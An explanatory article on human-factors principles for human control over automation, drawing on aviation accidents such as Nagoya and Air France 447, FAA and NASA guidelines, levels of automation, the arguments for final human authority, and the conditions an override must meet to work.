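# Principles of Human Control over Automation: Override, Following the Human's Lead, and Not Seizing Control

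## What the three principles say and where they come from

Human control over automation is a subject in human factors, the branch of engineering that studies how people and machines work together. Its central question is who decides what a partly automated system does, especially when the person's choice conflicts with the system's. Designers of aircraft, cars, weapons and software agents have returned repeatedly to three principles. Override means that a person can cancel, replace or stop what the automation is doing at any time, and the automation cannot prevent it. Following the human's lead means that the automation supports goals and plans the person has set. Not seizing control means that the automation never starts a transfer of authority from the person to itself without the person's consent at that moment. Most of the wording comes from civil aviation, as do many of the accidents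 that have tested these principles.

In one of those accidents, at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the pilots of an Airbus A300 commanded the nose down while the automation commanded it up. Rudisill, in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, a NASA review of cockpit experience, traces the conflict to a slip during a normal approach, when the crew switched on go-around mode, in which the autopilot abandons the landing and climbs. They pushed the control column forward to get back to the descent path, while the automatic trim moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface of the tail, to its full nose-up setting. Pilots normally disconnected the autopilot by applying force to the column, but the designers had disabled this method in go-around mode below a certain altitude, as a protection, so the crew had to disconnect it another way. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed.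 According to Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, the pilots believed they had completely disengaged the go-around.

Rudisill judges that the Nagoya crew could have recovered, either by letting the mode fly the aircraft or by disconnecting it. In a similar conflict at Moscow in 1991, the aircraft went through extreme pitch oscillations until the crew disconnected the automation and regained control. So an override existed at Nagoya, but the pilots' corrective action did not trigger it.

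### The basic terms

Automation is a device or system that carries out a function a person used to carry out. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, gives a similar definition and notes that, as a result, what counts as automation changes over time. A car's electric starter motor counted as automation while drivers still remembered the hand crank, but is now seen as part of the machine. Cruise control and autopilots still count as automation.

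Authority is the power to decide what the system does and to have that decision take effect. The Council used a narrower definition for machines, where automation has authority if it can carry out functions that the operator cannot override. Its example is envelope protection, flight-control software that keeps an aircraft within set limits of speed, angle and load. The Airbus A320 has hard protection, which pilots can override only by turning off certain flight control computers. The MD-11 and the Boeing 777 have soft protections, limits that the crew can exceed with extra effort.

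Final authority means having one's decision prevail when human and machine disagree. On an uneventful flight nobody can tell who has it, because both parties' decisions take effect. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome, whether or not one had the authority to shape it. At Nagoya, the pilots were responsible for the flight, but the automation had authority over the tail, under rules its designers had fixed long before. Rudisill describes this as one of the general problems of modern cockpits, where a designer's decision can take effect without the crew's consent and it becomes unclear "who is in charge".

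### From guidelines to an axiom

The modern catalogue of principles starts with Wiener and Curry's *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), although the three do not appear in it as rules. Wiener and Curry argued that engineers could by then automate most cockpit functions and should ask whether they ought to. They suspected that cockpit automation had already passed its best point. One of their cases was a twin-engine Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles. It carried a device that detects a loss of engine power after takeoff and feathers the propeller, turning the blades edge-on to cut drag. The device is meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A broken hydraulic hose set it off on a healthy right engine. The crew then made the error it was meant to prevent by shutting down the left engine, the only one still producing thrust, and the aircraft ditched fatally in the Pacific.

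Another case concerns who would hold authority if a machine made the decision. A DC-9's stall warning went off falsely as the aircraft reached takeoff speed at Denver. The crew had a split second to choose between stopping, which would almost certainly mean an overrun, and continuing in an aircraft that might not fly. They stopped and overran the runway, which severely damaged the aircraft and caused some injuries. Wiener and Curry observed that if the choice had been automatic, it would have rested with "some distant software designer", and they left readers to decide whether that was comforting.

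Wiener and Curry's fifteen guidelines mostly aim to keep a human monitor effective through understandable systems, a moderate workload and tolerable rates of false alarm. Three come close to the principle of following the human's lead. Automation should do the task the way the user wants. Operators should have a choice of automation where feasible, to suit different working styles. They should also learn to call on automation as a helper, because a computer has great difficulty detecting when a person is overloaded. No guideline requires an override or reserves command to the pilot. Wiener and Curry did predict that the larger decisions of a flight, such as diverting to another airport, would always stay with the pilot, citing complexity, software costs, legal liability and social pressure. That is a forecast about what society will accept, and it would no longer hold if society's views changed.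 They also warned that the guidelines lacked the detail of specifications and partly conflicted with one another.

Billings (1991), in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, replaced the forecast with a norm. He started from the premise that pilots and air traffic controllers will remain responsible for the safety of flight. US regulations fit this premise, since they give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority. Billings derived from the premise the axiom that "the human operator must be in command", and from the axiom a series of corollaries, most of which state what command requires in practice.

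To be in command, the operator must be involved, either by flying the aircraft or by actively managing the people and machines that fly it. Billings thought that some accidents happened at least partly because pilots were too removed from the details. He gave the example of a China Airlines 747 off San Francisco, whose crew did not notice after an engine failed that the autopilot was working at the limit of what it could do. To be involved, the operator must be informed, though Billings considered too much information at least as dangerous as too little. The operator must also be able to monitor the automated systems, because they fail, and digital computers fail unpredictably. The systems must therefore behave predictably in normal operation, so that a pilot can recognise when something is wrong.

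Two further corollaries make the supervision mutual. The first is that the automated systems must also monitor the human, who is fallible too. Billings had in mind errors that a computer can easily catch, such as a waypoint at a western longitude between two eastern ones, or an order to close the fuel valves on both engines of a twin-engine aircraft in flight, which crews had given at least twice. Judgement is harder to check. For example, a computer cannot distinguish a pilot's deliberate decision to do nothing from a lapse. The second corollary is that each element of the system must know what the others intend, because nobody can check an action against a purpose without knowing the purpose. Billings cited a study of in-flight emergencies in which handling the emergency led to another problem in about a third of cases, and thought better communication of intent would probably have prevented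 some of them.

The requirement that machines monitor people is in tension with the axiom, because a system that can recognise a pilot's error may also be able to block it. Billings's report allows software to forbid certain actions under specified conditions, and to query an irreversible order before carrying it out. A separate set of guidelines on control limits this authority. Automation "should not be permitted to become insubordinate", as Billings thought some engine controllers of the time might be. When they detected an overspeed, they cut the engine back to idle, whether or not the other engines were running, and the crew could not disable the feature. Designers should also let pilots exceed normal operating limits unless there are "truly compelling reasons" against it. Billings favoured soft limits, which pilots can exceed, because of cases like one incident report in which the crew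 of a wide-body airliner had needed an abrupt turn at 50 degrees of bank to avoid a collision.

Under the axiom, automation must be subordinate and should never assume command "except in pre-defined situations." Billings expected that systems that then only warned of terrain, traffic or wind shear would soon be able to act on their own. He asked whether that should be allowed but did not settle the question.

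### The FAA's rules of 2003

By 2003 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had put much of this into numbered rules in *Automation*, chapter 3 of its Human Factors Design Standard. The rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Rule 3.1.2 is a requirement: "Automated systems shall prevent the removal of the user from the command role." The discussion beneath it gives Billings's two reasons, that the user is ultimately responsible and that automation fails. The general rule on manual override, 3.1.1e, is only a recommendation, but rule 3.15.6 requires override for controls that are critical to the integrity of the system or on which lives depend.

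Rule 3.1.21 contains an exception that is central to later disputes. Under the rule, automation should not be able to veto a user's action without leaving a way around the veto, "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision". One of the two sources the FAA cites for the rule is a 1999 paper by Toshiyuki Inagaki on time-critical takeoff decisions, like the one the Denver crew had faced. The idea was older in other industries. The National Research Council described a standard practice in nuclear power under which any safety action needed within ten minutes of a major event must be automatic, while the operator watches with hands off. The catalogue included a time exception at least as early as 2003, so anyone who cites it as a source for unconditional human override has left part of it out.

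The exception covers only a veto, in which the machine blocks something the person does. It does not mention the machine starting an action of its own, or specify who judges that time has run out. In practice the designer has to make that judgment in advance, since a person without time to decide also has no time to judge whether the exception applies. The exception must also be reconciled with rule 3.15.6, which makes override mandatory where lives depend on the system, with no exception for lack of time. A designer can satisfy both with a system that refuses a command at the critical moment but has an off switch. The A320's envelope protection works in roughly this way.

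The rules on following the human's lead mainly concern decision aids, which are systems that help a person choose. These aids should give users data for a judgement rather than commands to execute (3.14.6), let them decide when and how to use the aids (3.14.3), and accept their direction on strategy (3.14.12). For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option (3.11.8). The rules on adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change, leave the user less control. Under rule 3.13.2, such help should not be introduced unexpectedly or when the user may not want it, but according to the discussion of that rule, the system may sometimes have to start the help itself.

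Each principle thus has a strong and a weak reading, and the wording of the sources often fits either.

| Principle | Wording in the sources | Strong reading | Weak reading | Exception in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | FAA: automation should "allow for manual override" (3.1.1e); for critical controls, override "shall be available" (3.15.6) | The person can stop or reverse any action at any moment with an ordinary control movement | Some means of override exists, even if it is slow or shuts down a whole system | FAA: a veto may stand if the user has no time to decide (3.1.21). Billings: "truly compelling reasons" |
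| Following the human's lead | FAA: decision aids should "assist, rather than replace, human decision makers" (3.14.6); automation "shall help or enable the users" (3.1.5) | The automation advises, and acts only on the person's direction | The automation may take initiative if it serves the person's goals | FAA: the system may need to start helping when workload changes fast (discussion of 3.13.2) |
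| Not seizing control | Billings: automation should "never assume command". FAA: no "removal of the user from the command role" (3.1.2) | No transfer of authority to the machine without consent at that moment | The machine may take over in circumstances that people approved in advance | Billings: "pre-defined situations". FAA: none stated in 3.1.2 |

At Nagoya, the automation met the weak reading of override but not the strong one. Even a control that meets the strong reading helps only if the person uses it, and Gawron reports that a 2013 working group on flight-deck automation found that pilots may be reluctant to intervene. The weak reading of following the human's lead underlies the military "associate", an automated assistant that can take initiative across a whole task domain while serving the human's goals.

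The 1980 and 1991 papers are NASA technical memoranda, which offered research guidance and never had the force of regulation. NASA released Billings's 1991 paper as a preliminary, unedited report. Billings restated the principles in a second memorandum in 1996 and a book in 1997, and the FAA cites the book as its source for rule 3.1.2. The FAA rules quoted here come from the 2003 edition, which the agency revised in 2016 as HF-STD-001B.

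### The ten levels of automation

Engineers often place such rules on a scale of ten levels that predates all of these documents. Sheridan and Verplank devised it for remotely controlled underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The FAA reprinted a later version in its 2003 chapter. The right-hand column below shows where the limits set by the three principles would fall on the scale.

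| Level | What the computer does | Where a principle draws its line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | |
| 2 | Lists all the options | |
| 3 | Shortens the list to a few | |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Following the human's lead, strong reading: the highest level for risky tasks under rule 3.11.8 |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | Not seizing control, strong reading: the highest level allowed |
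| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Override: the last level at which the person can stop an action before it starts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | From here up, not seizing control allows action only on the weak reading, with permission given in advance |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | |
| 10 | Acts alone and takes no account of the person | |

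Level 5 is management by consent, in which the machine acts only after approval, and level 6 is management by exception, in which it acts unless the human objects. Billings suggested that management by consent might keep pilots more involved, but added that nobody yet knew how to stop consent from becoming perfunctory. In practice, a pilot who approves everything by habit is close to level 7, at which the automation reports what it has done but the operator "cannot influence the decision", as the National Research Council put it. The Council saw no single right level for all systems. It supposed that most people would accept level 7 or higher in a washing machine, but no more than level 2 in a robot that looks after a baby.

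The main criticism of the scale is that people apply it to things it was not made for. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that the original table described decision making for "a single elemental decisive step". Researchers then applied it to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously they had taken the levels. This difference in scope affects all three lines in the table. For example, an airliner's yaw damper suppresses a side-to-side oscillation too fast for a pilot to control, and Wiener and Curry describe it as built in and unregulated by the crew. It belongs near the top of the scale for its own small step, but the pilot still commands the flight. The principles concern authority over the whole task, which cannot be determined from the level assigned to one step.

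Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels run in order from less machine power to more. A computer that lists the options ranks low on the scale, but if the person cannot learn the options any other way, the computer that filters them may hold more power than the person who picks one. This is a serious problem for rule 3.11.8, which treats suggestion as the most a machine can safely do in risky decisions. Sheridan had tried to fix the scale in later work with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens by applying the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Johnson and colleagues reply that this still leaves out how each party's work depends on the other's.

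They note one more gap, the most damaging for the principle of override. In the original description of level 6, the computer informs the human in time to stop the action, but the table of functions behind the scale has no entry for stopping. The scale covers who starts an action and who is told about it afterwards. The Nagoya crew had started the go-around themselves, by mistake, and needed a way to end it.

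## Why the human should have final authority

A human with final authority prevails in every disagreement with the machine, even when the machine is right. A rule that lets pilots end an unwanted go-around, as the Nagoya crew needed to do, will sometimes let a pilot end a necessary one. Designers should have a reason for accepting that risk, and engineers, lawyers and pilots have offered five, based on responsibility, machine fallibility, unforeseen situations, acceptance and law. These reasons rest on different facts, so a more reliable machine or a new statute can invalidate one without affecting the others.

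### Responsibility

This is the argument from which Billings derived his axiom of human command:

1. The person in command answers for the outcome.
2. Whoever answers for an outcome must be able to decide it.
3. So the person in command must have authority over the automation.

The second premise is partly about fairness, since it seems wrong to punish people for what they could not prevent. It also has a practical basis. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, and his colleagues described a "responsibility-authority double bind," in which people are responsible for a result but lack the authority to take the actions they think necessary.

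One of their examples is an expert system, a program that asks an operator for data and then gives a diagnosis. Even if its output is called "advice", the program directs the work while the operator remains responsible for the diagnosis. Operators are at fault if they reject a correct solution, accept a wrong one, or rightly distrust the program but fail to find a better answer.

The bind can also arise without a computer. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, managers at one nuclear plant ordered staff to follow written procedures exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so staff could be wrong whether they followed them or not. They quietly departed from the procedures, which let the work continue but hid the defects.

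Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, sees a related problem in US aviation rules. In a talk covered by Aerospace America (2026), she said that a pilot can delegate authority to automation and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. This applies to remote pilots too, and at any level of automation. The same regulation makes the pilot the final authority, but that legal authority doesn't match what the pilot can do in practice. Pritchett said that most automation cannot detect when it has reached its limits and alert the pilot, so pilots must notice a rare failure themselves and step in fast enough to recover.

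Simulation can reveal some mismatches between authority and responsibility before anyone flies. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, simulated arriving aircraft under 25 divisions of authority and responsibility between the cockpit and the ground. Their method identifies when mismatches will occur and how they affect each party's workload and the information the parties must exchange.

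*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with limited control over an automated system can take the blame for an accident, which protects the system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the flight controls reverted to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. A junior pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The pilots needed to lower the nose, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At extreme angles the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, so the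 correct action set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes on that model. Elish argues that certification rules also put the blame on pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the failure is treated as the pilot's.

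This case is awkward for the argument from responsibility, because the Air France pilots had full authority. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 also had full authority, and could have braked at any time. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and its autonomous mode disabled the safety features Volvo had built into the car. Yet the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. A formal power to override can therefore help create a moral crumple zone, by ensuring that somebody could have intervened. The argument holds only if "able to decide" in the second premise means having the information, time and skill to decide.

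A more radical objection challenges the first premise, because lawmakers can make somebody else responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself, and makes a company answerable instead. Even without such a law, a manufacturer was blamed for the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public.

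The argument supports giving authority to whoever is responsible for the outcome, so it favours the person on the spot only where that person is responsible. If the maker is responsible instead, the maker should have authority. A company that is liable for every crash, for example, has a good reason to stop a passenger from grabbing the wheel. Moving responsibility from the person to the maker seems to take deliberate legislation. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Data & Society's history of liability for autopilots and cruise control, found that the focus stayed on human responsibility even as machines did more of the work.

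Defenders of human authority can reply that a maker can pay for an outcome but is not there to decide it. The maker made its decisions months or years earlier, like the distant software designer in Wiener and Curry's Denver case. This matters less the better the designer foresaw the situation, a question discussed separately below.

### Machine fallibility

Even if nobody were ever blamed for anything, there would be a case for letting people overrule machines that break:

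1. Automation sometimes fails, through faulty parts, software errors or bad data.
2. A system that has failed often cannot detect its own failure.
3. A person who can overrule it can sometimes stop the failure from becoming an accident.
4. So a person should be able to overrule it.

McDaniel observed in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, a US Air Force laboratory paper from about 1988, that digital systems are generally more reliable than the equipment they replace, but their failures tend to be more severe and are often total. Some failures are so brief that mechanics cannot reproduce them. Pritchett reports that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots typically handle them quietly. In just over half of accidents, a technical fault occurs that the pilots cannot resolve. Accident statistics include these cases but omit the flights on which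 the crew resolved the fault, so they make pilots look worse than they are.

People are fallible too, and sometimes they overrule a machine that is right. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. Backup pumps started automatically, but the operators believed there was too much water and shut the pumps off, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Mike Gray, a journalist who covered the accident, later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened.

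People also fail by not overruling a machine that is wrong. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes a general tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. In one of McDaniel's examples, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner descended on autopilot into a Florida swamp while its crew of three dealt with a defective warning light.

Some simple arithmetic shows how demanding the argument becomes as machines improve. Suppose the machine is wrong in a fraction *m* of cases. The person catches a fraction *c* of its errors, but also wrongly overrules a fraction *f* of its correct actions. If every mistake is equally serious, the override reduces the total number of mistakes only when

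*m* × *c* > (1 − *m*) × *f*

If the machine is wrong once in 100 cases and the person catches 90% of its errors, the person must wrongly overrule fewer than about one in 110 of its correct actions for overrides to prevent more errors than they cause. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the limit falls to about one in 1,100.

One reply is that designers can lower *f*. The Three Mile Island operators had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Better instruments would have given them less reason to stop the pumps. Another reply is that some mistakes are more serious than others. A few needless go-arounds may be acceptable if they prevent one crash. Even so, only data on actual overrides can show whether real operators meet the condition.

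### Unforeseen situations

A machine can also do the wrong thing while working exactly as its designers intended:

1. Designers fix in advance how automation will behave, for the situations they foresee.
2. Situations that they did not foresee will occur.
3. A person on the spot may recognise that the planned response is wrong and find a better one.
4. So the person must be free to depart from the planned response.

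Billings reports one such incident, in which an airliner had to bank at 50 degrees to avoid a collision. Elish holds that most accidents are "edge cases", combinations of factors that nobody could anticipate. Woods and his colleagues similarly considered plans in general brittle when people or machines follow them by rote. But they also found that freedom to improvise is not enough. In emergencies, some nuclear plant operators kept following written instructions after circumstances had changed, while others saw that the instructions were inadequate but adapted them badly.

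In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) review machines that help people move, such as robotic arms for patients with impaired movement. They want the human to set objectives and make the strategic decisions while the machine handles the details of the movement, because autonomous systems often lack common sense and a fine understanding of human values. The point about common sense will weaken as machines get better at reasoning through new situations, but the one about values will last longer, because even a robotic arm that reasons well has to learn from its user which cup the user wants.

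The main weakness of the argument is its third premise, because the person who is supposed to improvise is often out of practice. On an average flight, a pilot flies by hand for two to seven minutes, according to the Volpe Center's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017), an account of an earlier talk by Pritchett. The Flight Safety Foundation reported a complaint from one conference audience that the industry expects crews to recover from any malfunction by hand, but normally requires them to use automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing. The two junior pilots on Air France 447 had done most of their flying in Airbus aircraft, which pilots spend more time monitoring than controlling.

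Pritchett would give automation the dull tasks, such as routine radio calls and system checks, and keep pilots flying. The FAA has already issued a safety alert that encourages more manual flying. On this view, pilots lose skill because of design choices, not because of a fixed limit on what people can do. Airlines would, however, have to give up some automation they already have.

Final human authority is harder to justify when time is short. According to SKYbrary's *Automation as alien*, if a human must act within a well-defined time window, automation "had better take control", at least to buy time for the human to recover. The article leaves open whether anyone can define such situations well and how long the machine should wait. If designers can define a situation, they have foreseen it, so the argument from unforeseen situations gives no reason to object to automation taking control.

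### Acceptance

The fourth argument is about what operators will tolerate:

1. Automation brings benefits only if operators use it.
2. Trained operators refuse systems that they cannot overrule.
3. So designers who want the benefits must let operators overrule the system.

McDaniel wrote that a fighter pilot must remain in command of the entire system, and that any other scheme "will not be acceptable". Designers at the time wanted to turn the pilot into a manager of an aircraft that mostly flew itself. Pilots rejected the idea because automation could not fly as well or as reliably as they could.

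Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, describe a similar experience in the military associate programmes, which had by then cost at least $240 million. Most of these projects faced cautious, mistrustful pilots, so the designers let an associate act on its own only in the service of the operator's goals and, whenever feasible, with the operator's authorisation. Pilots generally gave that authorisation on the ground before the mission, so advance permission, rather than a fresh request each time, was often what won them over.

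The A320 is a large exception to the second premise, since airline pilots have flown it since 1988 despite its hard protection. A more basic problem is that acceptance measures how comfortable operators are with a system, and they can be comfortable with a dangerous system or resist a safe one.

Operators' resistance can still be good evidence for the argument from fallibility. According to McDaniel, pilots had learned from accidents not to trust computerised systems, to check them constantly and to oppose total automation of critical functions. Farhadi and colleagues identify another source of resistance, users' loss of trust in systems that frequently override them without a clear justification. Explaining the overrides might fix that without changing who has authority. The argument that remains is modest but practical, because a safety system protects nobody if pilots switch it off.

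### Law and legitimacy

The last argument appeals to rules about who may decide:

1. For some decisions, the law names a person who must make them and answer for them.
2. A machine that can defeat that person's decision takes it away from the person the law chose.
3. So designers may not build such a machine unless the law changes.

The clearest such rule is the US pilot-in-command regulation, section 91.3, which makes the pilot "directly responsible for", and the "final authority as to", the operation of the aircraft. Elish notes that the wording has stood for decades and that courts have consistently upheld it. McDaniel concluded that all automation in a fighter acts on authority delegated by the pilot, who must be able to take it back at will, with "no exceptions".

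That conclusion goes further than Section 91.3, which governs who may decide how to operate an aircraft, not how manufacturers must build one. Regulators certified the A320 even though its software blocks some of the pilot's commands.

The law can also change to suit the technology, as it has for cars. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty that sets common traffic rules for its member states, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 13 requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and Article 8 requires that they always be able to. OICA's *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), a proposal from the international carmakers' association, noted that this duty had raised doubts about modern driver assistance. UNECE's *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014), a proposal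 before the UN's road safety forum, would have allowed systems that control a vehicle in place of the driver.

An amendment that took effect in 2016 treats a system as compatible with both articles if it meets international vehicle regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty itself therefore does not require override for systems that meet the regulations.

The forum adopted a second amendment, concerning the driver, in September 2020, according to the UK government (2021), and United Nations treaty records list its acceptance in January 2022. It added Article 34 bis, under which the requirement for a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic rules (English text in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen, 2021). The system may handle steering, speed, monitoring of the road and responses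 to traffic. This wording lets a vehicle satisfy the rule with no human driving it, although the UK called the change "merely clarificatory". The United Nations memorandum on the amendment cites the potential of automated driving to improve road safety.

The argument from law therefore holds only as long as the law stays the same. Its defenders can reply that for some decisions, mainly those about lethal force, who may decide is a separate question from who decides best. If a machine drove more safely than people, most of the case for a human driver would disappear, but a machine that selected targets more accurately than people would still leave open who had the right to order a killing. McDaniel argued that a fighter pilot holds a delegated authority to use lethal weapons and cannot pass it on to automation. Under his rules, the pilot must at least give informed consent before an otherwise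 automated system fires.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) shows that US policy makes the same distinction between cars and weapons. The Department of Transportation's framework for automated vehicles dropped the assumption that human control was necessary. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of 2012, by contrast, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. US officials preferred "judgment" because "control" could imply that a weapon needs constant human input. A US delegation to international talks explained that people can exercise judgment through automation, while an operator who approves each recommended strike by reflexively pressing a button exercises little judgment. The directive does include one element of direct control, which is that a weapon should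 stop or seek further input if it cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended.

The United States and China have also discussed the principle, but have put little of it in writing. After presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House said in a statement that both had affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). The eight points agreed at the September 2026 summit (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026) include a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but none mentions human control.

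The broadest commitment came out of the meeting between presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It is known from a television interview the next day, in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving a broad version that covers "any military decisions" and a narrow one that covers only "major" military actions or operations. China's written account, in Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), records Xi's more general call for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, which does not single out military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge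 of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

Even the broad version is weaker than final authority. A person can be "involved" in a decision by supplying data, or by approving strikes reflexively, as the US delegation described. Neither ensures that the person's judgement would prevail in a disagreement.

### Which principles the arguments support

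All five arguments support some form of override, but they give unequal support to the other two principles.

| Argument | Override | Following the human's lead | Not seizing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Strong, if the person can really use it | Moderate: a machine that directs the work can create a double bind even if it only advises | Strong: a seizure moves authority and leaves responsibility behind |
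| Machine fallibility | Strong, but weaker as machines improve | Little: a fallible machine may lead if someone can stop it | Mixed: the person it would take over from is fallible too |
| Unforeseen situations | Strong | Strong for goals, weaker for details | Strong only where designers could not define the situation in advance |
| Acceptance | Strong where operators insist on it | Moderate: pilots wanted the associate to serve their goals | Weak reading only: pilots accepted permission given in advance |
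| Law and legitimacy | Strong for pilots, optional for cars that meet international regulations | Little: these laws mostly concern who decides, not who proposes | Strongest for lethal force, where an override after firing may come too late |

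## What a working override requires

All five arguments for final human authority depend on the override working when someone uses it. At Nagoya, the pilots tried several ways of overruling the autopilot within a minute, and the aircraft still crashed. Whether an override works depends on what kind of action it is and what happens in the seconds before and after.

### Five acts called override

Engineers use the word for at least five acts, which differ in what the machine does afterwards.

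| Act | What the person does | What the machine does next | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoing a proposal | Rejects an action before it starts | Stays on and may propose something else | Refusing a suggested route |
| Overpowering an input | Pushes or steers harder than the machine | Keeps its goal and may push back | Turning the wheel against lane-keeping assistance |
| Redirecting the goal | Selects another mode or target | Keeps control and works towards the new goal | Switching an autopilot from climb to level flight |
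| Disengaging the system | Takes back control | Stops controlling but remains available | Pressing the autopilot disconnect button |
| Shutting it down | Cuts its power or ends the program | Nothing, until somebody restarts it | Pulling a circuit breaker |

Overpowering the machine is usually the quickest way to override it, because the person's hands are already on the control, but it leaves the person and the machine working against each other. Redirecting the machine keeps its help, provided the person knows how its modes work. Disengaging it gives the person the whole task at once, often at the worst moment. Shutting it down can also remove functions the person still needs. A rule that only requires "an override" lets the designer choose among these four methods.

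### Seven conditions and a time budget

An override is a chain of events that begins with the machine's action and should end with the system in a safe state. Each link in the chain is a condition:

1. The person knows that the machine is acting.
2. The person can tell that the action is wrong.
3. Enough time remains to prevent the harm.
4. The person can reach the right control.
5. The command takes effect.
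6. The machine does not resume the action by itself.
7. The state left behind is safe, or the person can make it safe in time.

An override fails if any one of its seven conditions fails, so it can be unreliable even when each condition usually holds. If each condition held in 95 of 100 emergencies, independently of the others, all seven would hold in only about 70. In real emergencies the conditions are not independent. For example, a single faulty sensor can trigger the wrong action and hide the reason for it.

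The time condition can be written as a budget:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act ≤ time until harm

An override works only if the operator has time to use it. Suppose a machine's error will cause harm in 10 seconds, and the operator needs 4 seconds to notice it, 5 to diagnose it and 3 to act. The operator will finish 2 seconds too late, even if the control is within reach, in perfect order and would pass inspection.

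A better alarm might cut the time to notice from 4 seconds to 1, which would bring the total to 9 seconds, 1 second under the budget. If the vehicle then takes 2 seconds to respond to the controls, the override is too late again. The figures also describe a typical operator, and a tired or busy one will be slower. Designers can instead lengthen the time until harm by limiting how fast or how far the machine can move something. If harm comes from a movement that builds up steadily, halving its speed doubles the budget to 20 seconds.

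### Nagoya: pushing against an engaged autopilot

The official account of the Nagoya crash, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), uses flight recorder data to time the events to the second. The sequence lasted 100 seconds.

| Seconds | Event | Override attempted, and result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer, flying by hand, triggers the go-around lever by accident | |
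| 7 | The captain tells him to "disengage it" | Redirecting: go-around mode stays on |
| 13 | Both autopilots come on in go-around mode while the first officer is pushing the control column forward | Overpowering: the aircraft flies level for a time |
| 15 | The stabiliser starts moving nose-up. The first officer apparently presses the trim switch, then again at 29 and 34 seconds | Overpowering: the switch does nothing while an autopilot is on |
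| 25 | The captain sees that go-around mode is still on and repeats his order | Redirecting: the mode stays on |
| 32 | The stabiliser comes close to its nose-up limit | |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects both autopilots | Disengaging: it works, but the stabiliser stays where it is |
| 52 | An automatic protection against stalling adds thrust, which pitches the nose up | |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward | The aircraft starts to climb |
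| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and increases thrust | The climb steepens |
| 80 | The stall warning sounds | |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground | |

The crew did disconnect the autopilots, 56 seconds before impact. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 264 of the 271 people on board died.

Nobody announced that the autopilots were on, and the investigators could not determine which pilot had engaged them. The stabiliser's movement was also easy to miss. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a sound normally warned of this movement, but it was designed to stay silent when the autopilot was in command. The position indicators were on the centre pedestal, out of sight of a pilot looking ahead, and the cockpit was dark.

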